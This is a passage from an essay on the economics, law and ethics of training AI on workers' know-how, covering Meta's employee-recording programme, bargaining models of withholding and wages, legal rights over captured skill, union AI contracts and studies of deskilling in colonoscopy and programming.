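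Taylor offered higher pay to men who followed his methods. But the methods dictated what each worker did, how he did it and how long he took, and workers went on strike in workplaces that introduced them.

Taylor learned from experiments as well as from watching workers. He spent 26 years studying how to cut metal, and his colleagues turned the results into slide rules that gave the right speed for a lathe without anyone having to ask a machinist. An employer who can learn from the machine needs less help from the person who runs it. Yokogawa was largely in this position with the butadiene column, because its controller learned on a simulator. The incinerator companies needed records of what their operators did, so those operators had more to withhold.

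### The machine tool that recorded its operator

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes record-playback, a technology of the late 1940s that resembled behaviour cloning. General Electric was among the companies that developed it. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat those movements and cut more parts like the first. Unlike a trained model, the tape held only one performance, so it could not adapt to a harder piece of metal or a worn tool.

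The rival technology was numerical control. A programmer in an office calculated the cutting tool's path from the engineering drawing and recorded it on tape as numbers. The US Air Force paid for much of the development, and numerical control prevailed.

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control to record-playback partly because it moved decisions off the shop floor. With record-playback, a machinist still chose the speed and depth of each cut, and the company needed him again for every new part. He could even have slowed production by deliberately working slowly during the recording, since the machine would repeat his pace. With numerical control, management could set the pace in advance.

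The technical explanation is that record-playback couldn't do what the Air Force needed. Aircraft parts had complicated curved surfaces, and some required the tool to move along as many as five axes at once. No machinist could steer a tool that way by hand, so there was nothing to record. A programmer could instead calculate the path from a mathematical description of the surface. When the design changed, the programmer could alter the numbers, whereas a machinist might have had to cut and record a new part.

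This explains the choice well for aircraft factories, but less well for ordinary machine shops. Those shops mostly cut simpler shapes, and early numerical control was expensive and often needed a skilled machinist standing by to fix problems. Noble's argument about managers' desire for control is strongest for these shops. But military money had already made numerical control the better-developed technology, so it is hard to tell how much that desire mattered by itself.

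Under record-playback, machinists remained necessary because each new part required a new recording. A model trained on enough recordings may handle parts that nobody recorded, so an expert who helps train one could lose the protection that record-playback offered.

### Keystrokes at Meta

In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it was installing software on their work computers to help train its AI models. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. According to an internal memo, Meta's models were still poor at tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

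Almost any office worker can use a dropdown menu, so this part of the programme threatened nobody's special expertise. But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a larger aim in another memo. He wanted AI agents to do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them, and the agents to see where employees "felt the need to intervene". Records of those interventions would contain far more of an experienced person's judgement than records of their clicks.

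Meta said it would not use the recordings to assess anyone's performance. It was also about to lay off 10 per cent of its workforce, about 8,000 people. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The programme did not extend to Europe because of privacy law and worker protections there.

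Some employees feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. Others worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. By May, protesters were handing out flyers for a petition, and colleagues in Britain had started a union drive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo announcing these changes did not give the criteria for an exemption.

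Later that month, Meta suspended the whole programme after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. A spokesperson quoted in University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* said Meta had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended two months later and that Meta would make it optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

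More than 1,800 employees, between 2 and 3 per cent of Meta's worldwide workforce, eventually signed the petition, though only the American staff had the software. Their protest seems to have won the 30-minute pause, but the security failure stopped the recording. The case is therefore weak evidence that workers can block capture by objecting to it. It is also unclear from the reports whether anyone quietly changed how they worked while the software was running.

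### What people withhold once they know

For an experiment in *Labor as Capital* (2025), Cullen, Li and Li recruited 1,039 employed Americans through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to watch one of two short videos. Both showed AI dealing with customers, filing expense reports and making slides, but only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of people doing them.

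Many participants had knowledge they could withhold. More than 80 per cent said their employer's documents lacked some of their know-how, such as how to deal with clients or manage projects. About 60 per cent had work-related information in personal messages, and a similar share had some in private AI chats.

People who saw the explanation were less willing to share their know-how. They scored 35 per cent higher on an index that combined several answers, including whether they would refuse to give a recorded demonstration of their skills or to document their work in detail. This is a relative increase in the index, so it doesn't mean that an extra 35 per cent of workers refused. They also scored 19 per cent higher on a second index, of intentions such as slowing down or avoiding monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

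These answers were hypothetical, and workers who say they would document less may document as much as before when a manager asks. The researchers therefore also asked about something the participants were already selling, their survey answers. Companies are developing AI systems that imitate survey takers, and seeing the explanation made people only about 3 per cent less willing to let the researchers use that day's answers to develop such a system.

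The team also asked how much people would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey designed to train a model of them. Those who had seen the explanation asked for $13 more than the others, or 25 per cent more. When the team reminded people that someone else might do the survey for less, the difference shrank to $4. The $13 difference was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that competition weakens people's resolve.

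A 2026 version of the study found a larger effect with money at stake. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that the researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for letting them use their past survey data. Of those who had seen a video explaining AI training, 41 per cent turned the bonus down, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. This time the video mentioned that AI could learn from the participants' own survey responses, which may have made the threat feel more personal.

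Some survey takers actually turned down $10, which shows that some people will give up money to keep their data out of a model. But they lost only the bonus, whereas an employee who refuses may annoy a manager, miss a promotion or lose a job. The know-how at stake is also usually worth far more than a few survey answers. A field study would have to compare what employees wrote down before and after they learned that their employer was training a model on it.

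Employees could resist without refusing openly. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) cites 2026 research by Cullen and colleagues in which 91 per cent of full-time workers surveyed named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. The most common choices were communicating off the record and writing less detailed documentation. Probably far fewer workers actually do these things than said they could.

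Much of this withholding would be hard to detect, because an analyst might also write shorter notes when busy, and a colleague might prefer to talk in the corridor just to be sociable. Withholding also harms people who have nothing to do with AI, such as a successor who needs the missing explanation.

### Why wages might fall after training

Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model of a firm that bargains with its workers in two periods. Suppose a worker produces 100 a year and her bargaining power gets her half of whatever she adds. Without AI, she adds 100 and earns 50. In the first period, though, the firm records her work and trains an AI system that can produce 40 without her. In the second period she adds only 60, so her wage falls to 30. In general, her wage is

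γ × (θ − α),

where θ is what she can produce, α is what the AI can produce in her place, and γ is her share. If α is greater than θ, the wage is zero.

She still does the job in this example and produces as much as before, but her wage falls because the firm has less to lose if she leaves. A worker who expects this will hold back some know-how in the first period to keep α low, even if doing so makes her less productive. If hiding know-how cost nothing, workers in the model could hide all of it, leaving the firm with no first-period output and a useless AI. Both the firm and its workers would then be worse off than if AI had never existed.

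Each worker's incentive to withhold know-how depends on what her colleagues do. If the AI copies only the best worker, and an equally skilled colleague has already let the firm record everything, she protects nothing by hiding the same know-how. The firm therefore needs cooperation only from enough workers to cover what the others withhold.

### Why wages might rise during training

Gans and Landry reach a more surprising conclusion about the period when the system is still learning. They start from an established theory of why firms pay workers more than the minimum needed to hire them. Managers can't watch everyone all the time, so firms have to make the job good enough that workers are afraid to lose it.

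Let *c* be what effort costs the worker per year, λ the yearly rate at which the firm catches and dismisses someone who shirks, and *V* the value of having the job instead of being unemployed, which economists call the worker's rent. Someone who shirks saves *c* but risks losing *V* at rate λ. Effort is worthwhile only if λ*V* is at least *c*, so the job has to be worth at least

*V* = *c*/λ.

Now suppose that a worker who cooperates also trains an AI system, which is ready to take over at rate μ. Effort now puts the job at risk too. A shirker teaches the system nothing and so delays the replacement, which means that shirking increases the risk of losing the job by only λ − μ. The threat of dismissal has become weaker, and the set-up implies that the job must now be worth at least

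*V* = *c*/(λ − μ).

If *c* = 1, λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a shirker lasts one year on average and training takes two. The rent then has to double, from 1 to 2, so a worker hired to train a replacement is better off than if the AI had never existed. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the wage without AI must cover the cost of effort plus 0.1 × 1, for a total of 1.1. With AI, it must also compensate for the risk that the job will end, so it rises to 1 + (0.1 + 0.5) × 2, or 2.2.

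The higher wage only helps people who get such a job. If that wage exceeds the combined value of the worker's output and the trained system, the firm hires nobody, so the job disappears and the AI never learns to do it. When a system learns slowly, however, a firm may create a job that would not otherwise exist and pay more than the worker produces, because the worker is also training a system the firm will own.

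The firm has to worry about obstruction as well as shirking. A worker could fix every fault and serve every customer but leave unusual cases unlabelled, so that the system learns nothing from them. In the model, this takes as much effort as cooperating, so workers will cooperate only if training would end their jobs no sooner than getting caught obstructing would. If a firm takes three years on average to notice missing labels, its workers will obstruct any training that would finish in two. To prevent this, the firm may train the system more slowly than the technology allows, even though nobody ends up obstructing.

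Gans and Landry's remedy is a bonus for finishing the training. If it equals the rent the worker would have had without AI, *c*/λ, the worker no longer loses anything by completing the system. In the example, the firm pays a bonus of 1, the wage goes back to 1.1, and training can run at full speed. The worker is then as well off as without AI.

A promise like this is hard to believe because, once the system works, the firm saves money by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed it. A contract could pay a machinist for each finished part, but nobody can easily measure how much of a model's skill came from one person's labelled cases. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to test whether the system is complete, and probably on who would run the test.

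The two models can both be right about the same workplace. Gans and Landry point out that wages might rise while a system learns and then fall for the workers who remain. They also assume that the firm sets pay when it hires someone to do a job that includes training the AI. Meta's employees already had jobs and pay when the recording software arrived, so under this model they have less reason to expect a raise. The model also doesn't fit a company that can train on years of old recordings, because its workers have already supplied the data.

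### Selling corrections by the hour

Some professionals train models for companies that don't otherwise employ them. Specialist firms recruit these contractors, who earn an hourly rate for writing difficult questions, listing what a good answer should contain, or correcting a model's attempts. A developer can then reward the model for answers that meet a doctor's or lawyer's criteria. Platformer reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which built its business on collecting data from contractors.

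Such a contractor knows what the work is for and can turn it down, which Meta's employees could not do in April. But Platformer describes many data labellers as closely watched and insecure in their jobs. A contractor sells knowledge that anyone in the profession might have, whereas an employee may know things about one company that no outsider could supply.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that experts train their replacements even when they are only checking an AI's work. When a senior lawyer corrects a clause in an AI's draft contract, the software can store the draft and the correction together as a training example. Experts earn high pay by handling cases that others can't, and each case they resolve on a system that records their work makes such cases a little more routine. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

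In their equation, society's stock of knowledge grows by

research + β*T*,

where *T* is the time experts spend on judgements that nobody can yet reduce to a measurement, and β is the rate at which digital systems capture those judgements. The second term doesn't depend on anyone intending to do research. It grows whenever experts do their jobs on a system that records them, and this is what Bosworth hoped to collect when Meta's staff intervened in an agent's work.

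A fixed β probably makes the process look smoother than it is. A model learns very little from the hundredth correction of the same mistake. It may also learn the wrong thing from a correction given without a reason, as in the brake light example. If the lawyer changed the clause because this client hates arbitration, a model could learn to remove arbitration clauses for every client.

Catalini and colleagues expect experts to help train the systems meant to replace them, because an expert gains nothing by refusing alone. Suppose 100 tax lawyers could each earn $5,000 by correcting a model, any 10 of them are enough to train it, and the finished model will cost each of the 100 $50,000 in lost work. A lawyer who refuses gives up $5,000 and will probably lose the $50,000 anyway. All 100 would be better off if nobody took part, but it would take 91 refusals to stop the training.

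Catalini and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the automation of experts proceeds "inevitably". Their argument depends on experts being interchangeable, but not all are. Bridgewater, for instance, could not rely on outside vendors to match its investors' judgement. A small group with rare knowledge can also reach an agreement more easily than a whole profession.

Some workers may want to train a model of themselves. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) analyse workers who invest in an "AI twin" that reproduces their style. The twin can help its creator produce better work more efficiently, but it could eventually replace the creator. A designer who controls her twin might reasonably accept that risk, particularly if rivals are training theirs.

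The columnist Sarah O'Connor argues in The Straits Times that people with hard-to-codify skills will have more leverage than they expect, because employers can't fine-tune models on their judgement without their active help. This seems right for an investor who has to label documents, or an engineer who has to explain why a design will fail. It is less true of a call-centre agent, whose employer may have been recording her calls for years. Cullen and colleagues note that AI firms often ask for recordings of a company's top performers, and an agent can hardly hide how she calms angry customers without doing her job worse.

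## What claim do workers have on skill captured from them?

A call-centre agent who can't withhold her know-how needs a legal right or a contract to get a share of the income from a model that uses it. Laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union mostly protect her freedom to use her skill in another job, but do little to stop her employer from keeping a copy of it.

### The employer's records and the employee's skill

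American employers own most of what their staff produce. Under the "work for hire" doctrine, the firm holds the copyright in anything an employee writes or designs as part of the job. Cullen and colleagues point out that this doctrine was meant for reports and designs, not for call recordings or computer logs, which firms once had no use for. But American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over such data, so the employer can set the terms in the employment contract. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which three quarters of American firms said they collected data on workers through surveillance tools, and nine in ten of those firms did not let workers opt out.

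British employers normally own the copyright in what their employees create at work. Rules vary across the EU, but employers there generally control the economic rights in software their staff write.

The leading English case on what a departing employee may take is *Faccenda Chicken Ltd. v. Fowler*. Quimbee's account of the case says that Barry Fowler, while working for Faccenda Chicken, developed a way of selling freshly slaughtered chickens from refrigerated trucks on set routes. He lost his job after he was charged with stealing chickens, though a court acquitted him. He then started a rival business and hired eight of Faccenda's employees, and Faccenda sued.

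In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, the High Court judge held that anyone may use trivial or public information, while trade secrets belong to the employer even if an employee knows them by heart. But much of what people learn at work is confidential but "necessarily remains in the employee's head" as part of their own skill. Employees must not use this knowledge for anyone else while still in the job, but may use it afterwards, even to compete. Brightmine's *Faccenda Chicken Ltd v Fowler and others* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling. Since no contract forbade it, Fowler and his colleagues were free to use what they knew about Faccenda's customers and prices.

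The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets leaves employees free to use skills they honestly acquired at work. American courts generally take a similar approach, although some will bar a former employee from a job in which using the old employer's secrets looks inevitable.

These rules worked reasonably well when workers took their skills with them. If Faccenda had trained a model on Fowler's routes, prices and sales calls, he could still have left and sold chickens, but he would have been competing with a model that copied his judgement. The ruling would not have helped him, because it decided only what he could use and did not address what the company had to give up.

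Fowler could not have taken the model with him, either. In *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis* (1987), a former employee had a copy of his employer's card index of customers. The court said that people who leave a job may freely use only the confidential information they inevitably carry away in their heads. Model weights resemble the card index because somebody has to copy them, but much of what they contain is the kind of skill that employees may normally keep.

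Courts would find it hard to separate a worker's skill from an employer's secrets in such a file. According to *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a summary of the Faccenda appeal, judges should consider whether a secret "can be easily isolated" from information the employee is free to use. In a trained model, a secret price list and an ordinary knack for calming customers may affect the same weights, so a court would probably let the employer keep the whole file.

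### What data protection and labour law add

European workers have further rights because recordings of their calls or keystrokes are personal data if someone can link them to a particular person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful reason to use such data, must tell staff how it uses the data, and must give them a copy on request. Regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as the reason, since few people can freely refuse their boss. Employers therefore tend to argue that their business interests outweigh the employee's privacy, and the employee can object. Britain has kept very similar rules. Workers can also use these rights to investigate their employers. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) does this for people who review harmful online content.

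The GDPR protects privacy, not skill. A log of valve movements may never have identified the operator, and an employer can sometimes remove the names from other records and train on what is left. The regulation doesn't entitle anyone to payment. In the United States, many state privacy laws exclude employment data, though California's has covered employees since 2023.

Some European workers can act through their representatives. A German employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the council could agree only if the employer limits AI training. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Spain's 2021 Riders Law entitles worker representatives to information about algorithms that influence working conditions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had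 until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, adds rules on data use, human oversight and consultation for companies such as delivery apps.

Most of these newer laws are about AI that makes decisions about workers, not AI that learns from them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions, and it includes a duty to tell staff before using a high-risk system on them. Neither rule would stop an employer from training a model on its staff's emails.

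Singapore has dealt with training more directly, in guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI that its data protection commission issued on 20 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-Specific Notification Requirement* (2026) explains that a company can no longer get valid consent for large-scale training by telling people that it may use their data for "new product development". It has to tell them which data it will use, how it will use them in training, and what the model is for. According to Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026), one of the commission's reasons is that data may be hard to remove or correct once a model has absorbed them.

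The company must give the notice only if it relies on consent, and it may be able to rely on an exception for research or business improvement instead. Lee (2026) adds in *When must firms inform customers about using their personal data* that companies don't have to offer an opt-out. The guidelines are also written for people who use a company's products. A bank would have to consider them before training an assistant on customers' phone calls, but they don't specify what the bank owes the employees who answered those calls.

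### What actors and writers have won

Unions have obtained more specific promises, mainly in Hollywood. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's guidance for members, *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer still owns everything it creates from a performer's work on a film, but can't use a replica without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

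The right to refuse consent protects actors less when they need the job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) acknowledges that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a digital replica. Producers were already requiring scans as a condition of employment before their deal with the union. The deal gave performers advance notice, so they no longer first learn of the demand on set.

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 deal left open whether studios could train AI on performances. The union says its 2025 contract for commercials bars advertisers from using performers' data to train AI without consent, and requires them to pay one and a half times the session fee, plus the usual holding and use fees, to generate a performance with a replica. The replica therefore costs more in fees than the performer would, though the advertiser may save on the shoot.

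Actors in film, scripted prime-time drama and streaming have a newer contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Screen Daily reports that 91.4 per cent of voting members approved it. It also covers synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* says producers declared that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, explained in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same things, but only a replica is based on an identifiable union member, who must consent and be paid.

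In 2023, writers won a deal that bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the deal did not settle whether studios could train models on writers' scripts.

The Writers Guild of America's next agreement, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, has a narrow clause on AI training. A studio must notify the guild if it licenses scripts, for payment, to an unaffiliated company that will use them to train a commercial, public-facing system to create new material (WGA, 2026). If the guild asks, the studio must then meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause doesn't require the studio to pay writers or ask their permission. It also doesn't apply if the studio trains its own model or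 gives the scripts to a sister company, though the guild can still request meetings twice a year about how the studio uses generative AI.

These contracts cover only people who work under them, and about nine in ten American employees do not belong to a union. They would also be hard to copy in most offices. A model trained on 500 agents' calls is more like a synthetic performer than a replica in which an actor can recognise her own face, because no agent can identify her part of the model.

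### Two workers with the same know-how

Lawmakers could give workers rights over the records themselves. Cullen and colleagues compare several such rules using their model of wage bargaining, in which a worker's pay depends on how much the firm would lose without her.

Suppose Ana and Ben do the same job equally well. Each produces 100 a year and is paid half of that. In the first year, their employer records both of them working. In the second, it can train an AI system that raises the output of each job to 160, with or without a skilled worker. A system trained on either worker's records is as good as one trained on both.

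If the firm owns the records, it can produce 160 in each job without Ana or Ben, so their second-year pay falls to zero. Giving each of them ownership of their own records doesn't help. Ana can threaten to withdraw hers, but the firm would still have Ben's, so the loss it would suffer is

output with both sets − output with Ben's set alone = 160 − 160 = 0.

Bargaining alone, neither Ana nor Ben can demand anything. But if they own the records jointly and bargain together, refusing leaves the firm with no AI and no workers. The two jobs produce 320 with the AI, so Ana and Ben can demand 160 between them, or 80 each. The AI has raised total output by 120, and they get half of that gain.

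| Rule for the second year | Total output | Pay for each worker | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training with work records | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Firm owns the records | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Each worker owns their own records | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Workers own the records jointly | 320 | 80 | 160 |

The row for firm ownership assumes that Ana and Ben hid nothing in the first year, which is unlikely if they knew what was coming. Individual ownership removes the reason to hide know-how, because recording more never lowers a worker's own pay, though it does lower a colleague's. Individual ownership was still the most popular option among the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed.

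Individual ownership works much better if workers know different things. Suppose Ana's and Ben's records each contribute 80 to the system's output of 160 in each job. Without Ana's records, the AI could produce only 80 in her job, and Ben would do better working unaided, at 100. The firm would lose 80 on her job and 60 on Ben's, a total of 140, so she could demand half of that, or 70. This is why Bridgewater's investors could probably bargain alone and call-centre agents could not. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Its value to an ordinary employee would also depend on how much their knowledge differs from their colleagues'.

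The example covers only the second year. Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership can leave workers worse off over both years, but their proof requires at least three workers. With only two, the firm would pay extra in the first year to record both, because if it recorded only one, that worker could hold out for a high price. With three, the firm can do without any one of them and still have a spare set.

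A profit share can produce the same result as joint ownership, and in the model the workers could take a fixed share of output. But without control of the records, they have less power to insist on a good share. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaced them. Unlike higher wages, shares would keep paying after a layoff.

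### Where the model may mislead

Joint ownership does so well in the model partly because the workers can still withdraw their records when they bargain. If the firm has already trained the system, they would also need a right to make the firm stop using it. The model leaves out other sources of know-how. Ana and Ben would have little power over a firm that could buy similar records from a competitor or, like Yokogawa, train its controller on a simulator.

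The model has one firm and a union without internal disputes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that real unions would struggle to divide the money, because a top performer's records may be worth far more than a beginner's. If the split were equal, the top performer might be tempted to make a separate deal. A real union might also demand too much and block a useful system, whereas bargaining in the model always ends in agreement. Their 2025 draft is labelled preliminary, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that a March 2026 version reached the same conclusion about collective bargaining.

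### Do workers deserve to be paid?

Many people would say Ana deserves a share because she worked hard to become good at her job. In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2017) considers a similar claim about people whose data make money for online platforms, and finds that the everyday idea of work, which emphasises effort and importance, gives little support to treating such data as labour. Workers have a better claim to captured skill, since it may take 20 years to acquire. But being recorded takes Ana no extra effort, and her employer has already paid her for the calls.

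Her best reply is that the wage was for answering calls, and that neither side considered a permanent copy of how she does it when they agreed on the pay. This is persuasive for people who took the job before such copies were possible, but weaker for someone who accepted the pay knowing that her work would train a model, provided she had a real choice.

Jonker's other way of deciding what counts as labour depends less on effort. Labour law exists largely because workers bargain from a weak position, and on this view people who supply data may need protection for the same reason. Ana and Ben fit this argument well because each could replace the other, so they would get nothing for their records however hard they had worked to learn the job.

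Authorship supports a narrower claim. A nurse's judgement is harder to attribute than a screenwriter's script because it is scattered through thousands of notes that also record what patients and doctors said. Employers could still give credit where they can trace it. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (2023) warns that staff may consult an AI system instead of the colleague whose knowledge it holds, and come to see the system as the expert. The paper recommends keeping the context of the original knowledge, which could be as simple as showing who wrote the note behind an answer. This would cost employers little, but it wouldn't pay workers for their knowledge.

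Ana also owes much of her skill to other people. An older colleague may have taught her how to calm an angry caller, and her employer may have paid for the training. It would be odd for her to collect the whole value of a technique just because she was at the desk when the recording began. This is a good objection to treating skill as purely individual property, and it applies equally to the employer owning all of it, since the employer did not invent the technique either. It could be a reason to pay a wider group, including former employees whose calls are in the training set, or to put some of the money into teaching newcomers.

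The public has an interest in spreading skill, too. Cullen and colleagues mention NYUTron, a medical model trained on ten years of doctors' and nurses' notes from the NYU Langone hospital network. If every clinician could veto the use of their notes, a few refusals might make such a model worse for patients. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI could open exclusive occupations to more people, but could also make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable. When a model helps novices become competent, they benefit, but veterans lose their pay premium.

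This is a strong argument against individual vetoes but a weak one against payment. Patients benefit from a good model whether or not the hospital shares the proceeds with its nurses, as long as paying them doesn't make the model too expensive to build. The public interest also doesn't justify letting an employer keep the model to itself. The Faccenda ruling let Fowler's know-how spread to a competitor, whereas a company that keeps a model of its best salesperson on its own servers spreads that skill only to its own staff.

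## Do practitioners lose a skill once a model performs it?

A salesperson who wins a share of the income from a model of her work can still lose the skill. People call this deskilling, but the word covers three losses, and each needs different evidence. A skilled person can get worse from lack of practice. A newcomer who always has help may never learn, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues call never-skilling in *AI as Teammate* (2026). A trade can also stop training people because it no longer needs the work that beginners do. A study of experienced doctors can't show whether students will learn, and neither that study nor one of students can show whether anyone will hire the students as trainees.

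### Do experienced doctors get rusty?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

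Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

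Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. But the study had no comparison group of centres without the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI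 alone was responsible.

Deskilling alone does not easily explain another of the study's results. On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had it. Earlier randomised trials had found that such tools raise the rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had only become less attentive when working without the tool, it should have made up for this when it was on. Different patients or a heavier workload would have lowered the rates both with and without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them were also switching between working with and without AI and may have been doing worse than usual without it. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could also be due to chance.

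Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start.

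Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be real but temporary. A three-year study of 53 doctors counts against this explanation. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors performed colonoscopies both with and without AI. Those who already had high detection rates kept improving without it, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

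The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a moderate loss either, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The tool had not helped those doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies. Someone who hands a task over completely for five years would probably get much rustier, but none of these studies tested that.

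### What newcomers learn with an assistant

Unlike an experienced doctor, a beginner has no existing skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

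Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that programmers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. The assistant did not save significant time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes asking it questions. The programmers without it ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned more.

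Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
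| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without the assistant, or better. Having the assistant write the code did not always prevent learning, since the two highest scorers did that and then asked how the code worked. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so more curious or more capable people may have asked better questions. The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, for a flat fee, which encouraged them to hand the work to the assistant. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

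Employers may find it hard to make trainees practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

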